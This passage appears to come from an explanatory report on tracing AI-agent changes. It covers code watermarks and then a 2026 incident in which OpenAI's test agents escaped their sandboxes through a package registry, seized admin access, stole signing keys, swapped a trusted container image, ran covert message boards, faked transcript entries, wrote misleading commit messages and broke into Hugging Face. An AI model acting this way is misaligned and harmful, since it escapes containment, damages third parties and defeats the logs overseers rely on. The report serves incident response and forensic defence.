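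Choi and colleagues designed a watermark to survive lighter edits. Their software modifies finished code, so it doesn't need access to the model. It stores a short identifier, such as "gpt4", in the style of variable names (`num_val` or `NumVal`) and in choices between equivalent expressions, such as `a < b` and `b > a`. It repeats each bit in several places where possible, and an error-correcting code repairs some of the damage from edits.

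In tests on 1,750 Python files, the detector read every identifier correctly before any edits and raised no false alarms. Changes to spacing, comments or blank lines had no effect, because the signal isn't stored there. With eight variables renamed, the detector still recovered 97.6% of the identifiers. A team that enforces one naming style would probably do more damage, since its tools would change every unusual name at once.

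Watermarks are much less likely to survive rewriting by another model, which chooses its own names and expressions. Choi and colleagues argue that no watermark of this kind can withstand a complete rewrite. Other approaches do better against partial changes. *SWaRL* (2026) trains the generator to leave a more durable signal, and its detector still had AUCs of 0.819 and 0.884 on one set of tasks after two small models refactored the code. *RoCoMark* attributes earlier failures to training that didn't include realistic rewrites. Agents now refactor code routinely, so an operator should expect many watermarks to disappear within a few years.

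Letting anyone query a watermark detector also makes the watermark less secure, because someone can change the code a little at a time until the detector stops finding the signal. Choi and colleagues would therefore let only the provider's service check code. They also write that no watermark in use today is adequate for tracing code to a particular model. The company can therefore infer almost nothing about the plugin's origin from the absence of a watermark.

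### What a better detector couldn't show

A perfect detector could establish that a model wrote the plugin, but not who added it. Ada might have copied the code from a chat window and saved it in the database herself, which would make it human-configured, or an agent might have written it and added it without asking. The code would be identical in both cases.

The reverse problem arises with text-tools. An agent chose and installed the package, but volunteers wrote it, so a perfect detector would correctly call it human-written. "Who made this?" covers four questions, and a detector addresses only who wrote the code. It can't show who selected it, who approved it or whose credentials put it into service. Some changes also have almost no style to analyse. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 to 60 seconds, the new number looks the same as one a person typed.

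Style may suggest which family of models wrote a piece of code, but even the family is hard to identify. Orel and colleagues tested detectors on classifying code as human-written or as the output of one of 11 model families, and the best had a macro F1 of 0.33. It recognised 81% of the OpenAI samples, which came from two closely related models, but only 7% of DeepSeek's. Recalling an agent's code requires identifying the exact release of the model or harness, which is a much finer distinction.

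*Agent or Human?* describes a dispute in which a project had to judge a change's origin by its appearance. A contributor to an open-source media player submitted a change that added 8,770 lines across 95 files. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had provided only autocompletion. The commits had no agent marks, so the available evidence couldn't show who was right.

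### Using scores to decide what to review first

*Agent or Human?* accepts that detectors can't replace recorded attribution, but argues that their scores can still help people decide what to review. Of the 1% of commits that scored highest in the main test, 32% were by agents, compared with 5.9% of all commits. That 1% included only 5% of the agents' commits, however, so checking the highest-scoring commits can find some agent work quickly but can't show that the other commits are human.

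An operator with hundreds of unattributed files could reasonably use scores this way. Files that can do the most damage should come first, whatever their score. The operator should record the score in a separate field, with the detector's version and the date, and leave the file unattributed until someone finds better evidence. A high score for the plugin might justify another search through old session logs.

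## Reconstructing agent changes after the 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face had to search through old logs after hundreds of AI agents had changed systems at both companies. Investigators had to work out what had changed and which agents had changed it.

OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It ran the agents in isolated sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The agents could install packages through an internal registry running JFrog's Artifactory. They altered the registry, used it to exchange messages and reached the internet through it. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them entered Hugging Face's production systems, looking for information that would help them pass the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning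 and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the agents added, and when OpenAI found it

OpenAI's technical report dates many of the changes:

| Item | When it appeared | When OpenAI found or removed it |
|---|---|---|
| First file that agents wrote to the registry | 20 April | Dated in hindsight |
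| Two accounts with administrator powers | 26 June | Responders found at least one on 5 July |
| Plugins that could run commands | From 26 June | Found on 5 July |
| Unauthorised repositories and changed settings | Not stated | Found on 5 July |
| A container image stored under a trusted name | From 9 July | Not stated |
| 22 administrator accounts | At least one on 19 July | Removed on 20 July |
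| 6 pods (groups of containers that Kubernetes runs together) | Not stated | Terminated on 20 July |
| 311 repositories that agents used for messages | Not stated | Disabled on 20 July |
| A related model checkpoint (a saved version of a model) | Not stated | Found on 29 July |

OpenAI found the first unauthorised accounts and plugins when engineers were restoring the registry, which heavy agent activity had made unavailable late on 4 July. There had been earlier signs. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board around 26 May, and on 27 June an alert led responders to agents exchanging messages through the registry. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The two accounts were a day old by then and would have appeared in a list of the registry's administrators.

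The date of the first file is uncertain. The narrative in OpenAI's report begins on 8 May, when an agent accidentally wrote a file to the registry, but the report's table of events dates the first known file to 20 April. The table lists that file as the earliest confirmed case on that copy of the registry, so there may have been earlier ones.

Two of the items, the repositories and the checkpoint, don't fit neatly into the agent-introduced class. OpenAI describes the 22 accounts and 6 pods as created by models, but says only that agents used the 311 repositories for messages. Some of these may have been ordinary repositories that agents misused. For example, METR found that the main message board was in one of the registry's existing caches. The agents hadn't added the checkpoint, which was a model from the same family as the research model. It was still handling a little traffic six days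 after OpenAI's staff had reported all such workloads shut down. An inventory of running models would have been the natural way to find it sooner.

### One credential for many agents

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the registry so that their agents could install packages. That access was enough for the agents to start the message board. The registry's log recorded the shared credential, which couldn't identify the agent that had posted a message.

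METR's team had to work backwards from messages on the board, searching the agents' transcripts for the actions that had written them. This worked because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and the agents happened to begin nearly all their messages with the same two letters, which made the messages easy to separate from other entries.

The names agents gave themselves were a poor substitute for registered identities. One of the most active agents called itself PHASEONE10841, and a later agent with the same task also used "PHASEONE" in its name. METR's team at first thought the word referred to a phase of a project, and learned that it was a name only on its third visit to OpenAI.

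OpenAI stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads on 5 and 6 July. That closed one route to administrator access, but it didn't give each agent its own identity. On 9 July, agents obtained anonymous tokens from the registry. These tokens were valid for a year and were even less useful for attribution than the shared credential. The separate short-lived session tokens described earlier would have helped only if the registry had also refused requests without one.

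### A trusted name on a different image

From 9 July, agents in one workload caused the registry to store their own image under the name of a trusted image from another benchmark. Anyone who later requested the trusted image by name could have received the agents' version. OpenAI confirmed the substitution but found no evidence that another workload had downloaded or run the agents' image.

An approval tied to the image's name would also have covered the substitute. Tying the approval to the image's digest would have prevented this, as long as the container software requested the image by that digest.

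The digest has to come from outside the cache. An engineer who requested the trusted image from the altered cache and approved the digest it returned would have approved the agents' version. It is safer to take the digest from the publisher or from a build record that predates the agents' access.

OpenAI found that nobody ran the image, but that finding depends on how reliable the logs behind it are. Agents had administrator access to the registry by 13 July, so the registry's own download log would be weaker evidence than logs from the machines that start containers.

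### Keys left in the rebuilt registry

OpenAI took the compromised registry offline on 5 July and had a rebuilt one running early the next day. On 13 July, agents stole the key that the new registry used to sign administrator tokens. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents running on a different internal model found stored key material, and code for using it, in parts of the cache that anyone could read. They used the key material to regain administrator access.

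OpenAI attributes this material to earlier activity in the incident but doesn't give a date. The recorded theft of the key came a week after the rebuild, so agents probably left the material in the rebuilt registry while OpenAI believed the problem was under control. It is less likely that the material survived the first clean-up.

Whoever holds a signing key can keep making new administrator tokens, so deleting suspicious accounts would not have prevented the second break-in. Cleaning up therefore requires replacing every key and credential that an agent could have read, even if no log records the agent reading it.

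The reuse also makes a recall harder. If OpenAI had searched only for changes made by the first model, it would have missed the administrator account that an agent created on 19 July. Searching only the session that created the account would not have shown where the agents' access came from. A complete record would link the account to that session, the session to the files it read, and the files to the earlier session that left them.

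### How Hugging Face recovered 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its reconstruction in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary, according to which the company recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 groups. The work had four main parts:

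1. **Getting the agents' own logs.** The agents had taken over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, was running, and they used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from there.
2. **Identifying the actions.** Investigators matched the log entries to shell commands and to submissions that the agents had made to the test application.
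3. **Comparing them with Hugging Face's logs.** These came mainly from the machines that process datasets and from the interface that other programs use to reach them.
4. **Decoding the contents.** The agents had split up and encrypted much of their material. Hugging Face deciphered most of it with the help of GLM-5.2, an open-weight language model.

The logs from outside were essential. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number of actions for each day:

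| Day | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

The first two days account for 4,914 actions, 28% of the total. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of data from a Hugging Face production machine to 11 July, so Hugging Face's production logs probably contained little about those two days.

Hugging Face was also lucky that in many cases the agents left the encryption keys with the files, according to Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which is based on an article in The Register.

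Hugging Face used language models to do much of the log reading. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's view that reconstructing so many actions by hand was impractical. Hugging Face first tried models hosted by other companies, but their safety systems blocked requests that contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the hosted models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. Running the model locally also keeps any stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

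Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed, so they do not represent 17,600 changes. An engineer cleaning up needs the result of each action as well as the command, much as an install log should include the exit status.

The total also includes only what investigators could recover. In September, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* described more than 80,000 pieces of agent material that outside researchers had reassembled from public web links, which had stayed online for over two months. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence and said it duplicated items the company already knew about, but the company hadn't known about this collection of links. The two totals count different things, so the difference between them doesn't mean that Hugging Face missed 60,000 actions. The links show that material left by agents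 can remain on services that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face controls, where an internal inventory won't find it.

### How the two companies connected their investigations

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it had concluded that an autonomous agent system was responsible but didn't know which model it used. According to Red Sky Alliance, the agents repeated steps that had already succeeded, mixed sophisticated work with pointless commands, and filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text. Like the style of a piece of code, this behaviour was evidence that an AI was involved, but not of who operated it.

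OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, with no apparent connection to Hugging Face. On 20 July, three matches connected the cases:

- **Credentials.** OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at an outside service, and they asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response.
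- **A hostname.** The network name of OpenAI's registry appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An account.** So did the outside account where OpenAI had found the files.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the reply about the credentials as the moment OpenAI realised that the two incidents were the same. That match alone was only suggestive, because agents had found some of the credentials they used on the public internet, where an unrelated intruder could also have found them. They had also got into the outside account with a leaked credential. The hostname is harder to explain as a coincidence because it belonged to an internal OpenAI system. All three together left little doubt that the incidents were the same.

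Tracing the whole chain required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face had evidence of what happened on its own systems and at the agents' base, and OpenAI had the transcripts. Operators should keep hostnames, account names and file digests in a form they can share quickly. They can also compare lists of stolen tokens by exchanging digests of the tokens, which is safe if the tokens are long and random.

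### Gaps in unusually rich records

Investigators established which models took part and the order of the main events, using far better records than most operators would have. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the models' reasoning and actions, most very long, and a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The analysis used about $400,000 in computing credits.

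Even so, some activity was missing from the transcripts. To measure how much, METR's team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's work, partly because containers had been reset, and an unknown share ended early. An operator can run the same check by picking a random sample of known changes and counting how many can be traced to a session.

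The transcripts also had a start and end time but no time for each action. METR's team estimated the action times and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 tool calls. Because these times are estimates, the order of closely spaced events is uncertain.

METR found false entries in over 7% of the transcripts, where agents had experimented with making a transcript show one command while a different one ran. All the cases it found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both findings could be correct if the logs accurately recorded what the agent requested but something else ran. That possibility gives operators another reason to compare session logs with the kernel's record of processes.

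Deleted records are harder to rule out. METR's team saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. But OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the registry. If OpenAI had sent regular checkpoints of the board to a separate machine, as a transparency log does, investigators could have tested whether earlier entries had changed.

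The analysis added uncertainty because METR's team had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models under investigation, and the team couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

Hugging Face checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that finding that no unauthorised package shipped doesn't mean agents lacked the access to change one. An agent did modify a private Hugging Face code repository and open a draft pull request, which was closed without being merged. METR found that the agent had given the commit an innocuous and inaccurate message, so anyone sorting commits by their descriptions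 would have missed it.

### When to rebuild instead of sorting

According to Red Sky Alliance, Hugging Face rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure from clean images. It didn't try to classify everything it found. The one-third figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), to which Hugging Face contributed. SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a course description, also attributes the figure to Hugging Face. Red Sky Alliance doesn't specify whether it means a third of the machines, clusters or services.

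The agents had scattered code from security exercises across the systems, and it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Hugging Face's team struggled to tell the harmless exercise code from real rootkits, and rebuilt any system where they had doubts. They couldn't determine whether a file was dangerous just from knowing that an agent had put it there.

Sorting OpenAI's registry cache to save the few entries from ordinary use would make even less sense, because a cache contains copies of files that the company can download again. The cache contained about 20 million files and directories. About 1.2 million were parts of messages, and METR's first impression from a sample was that less than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use.

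A rebuild is safer in some situations and of little use in others:

| Situation | Safer choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent had administrator access to the machine | Rebuild | It could have changed the logs and tools that an engineer would use for sorting |
| Engineers can't tell harmless leftovers from dangerous ones | Rebuild | A wrong guess leaves a way back in |
| The company can recreate the system from pinned, approved sources | Rebuild | Sorting saves little |
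| The system holds the only copy of some data | Sort | A rebuild would destroy the data or copy the problem across |
| The changes are accounts or settings at an outside service | Sort, and replace the credentials | Rebuilding the company's machines doesn't affect them |
| An agent made a few changes, and logs beyond its reach record them | Sort | Engineers can check and undo each change |

Most clean-ups need both. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised machines but checked its images and packages, and it replaced credentials separately.

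A rebuild also fails if the cause of the problem remains. OpenAI brought the rebuilt registry online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, and agents reached an outside website less than 47 hours later. The company had blocked the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator access, but the registry had other flaws, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. In the second clean-up, it stopped the tests before rebuilding the affected systems and later removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes.

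OpenAI preserved the agents' files from the outside account before removing them. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two investigations.
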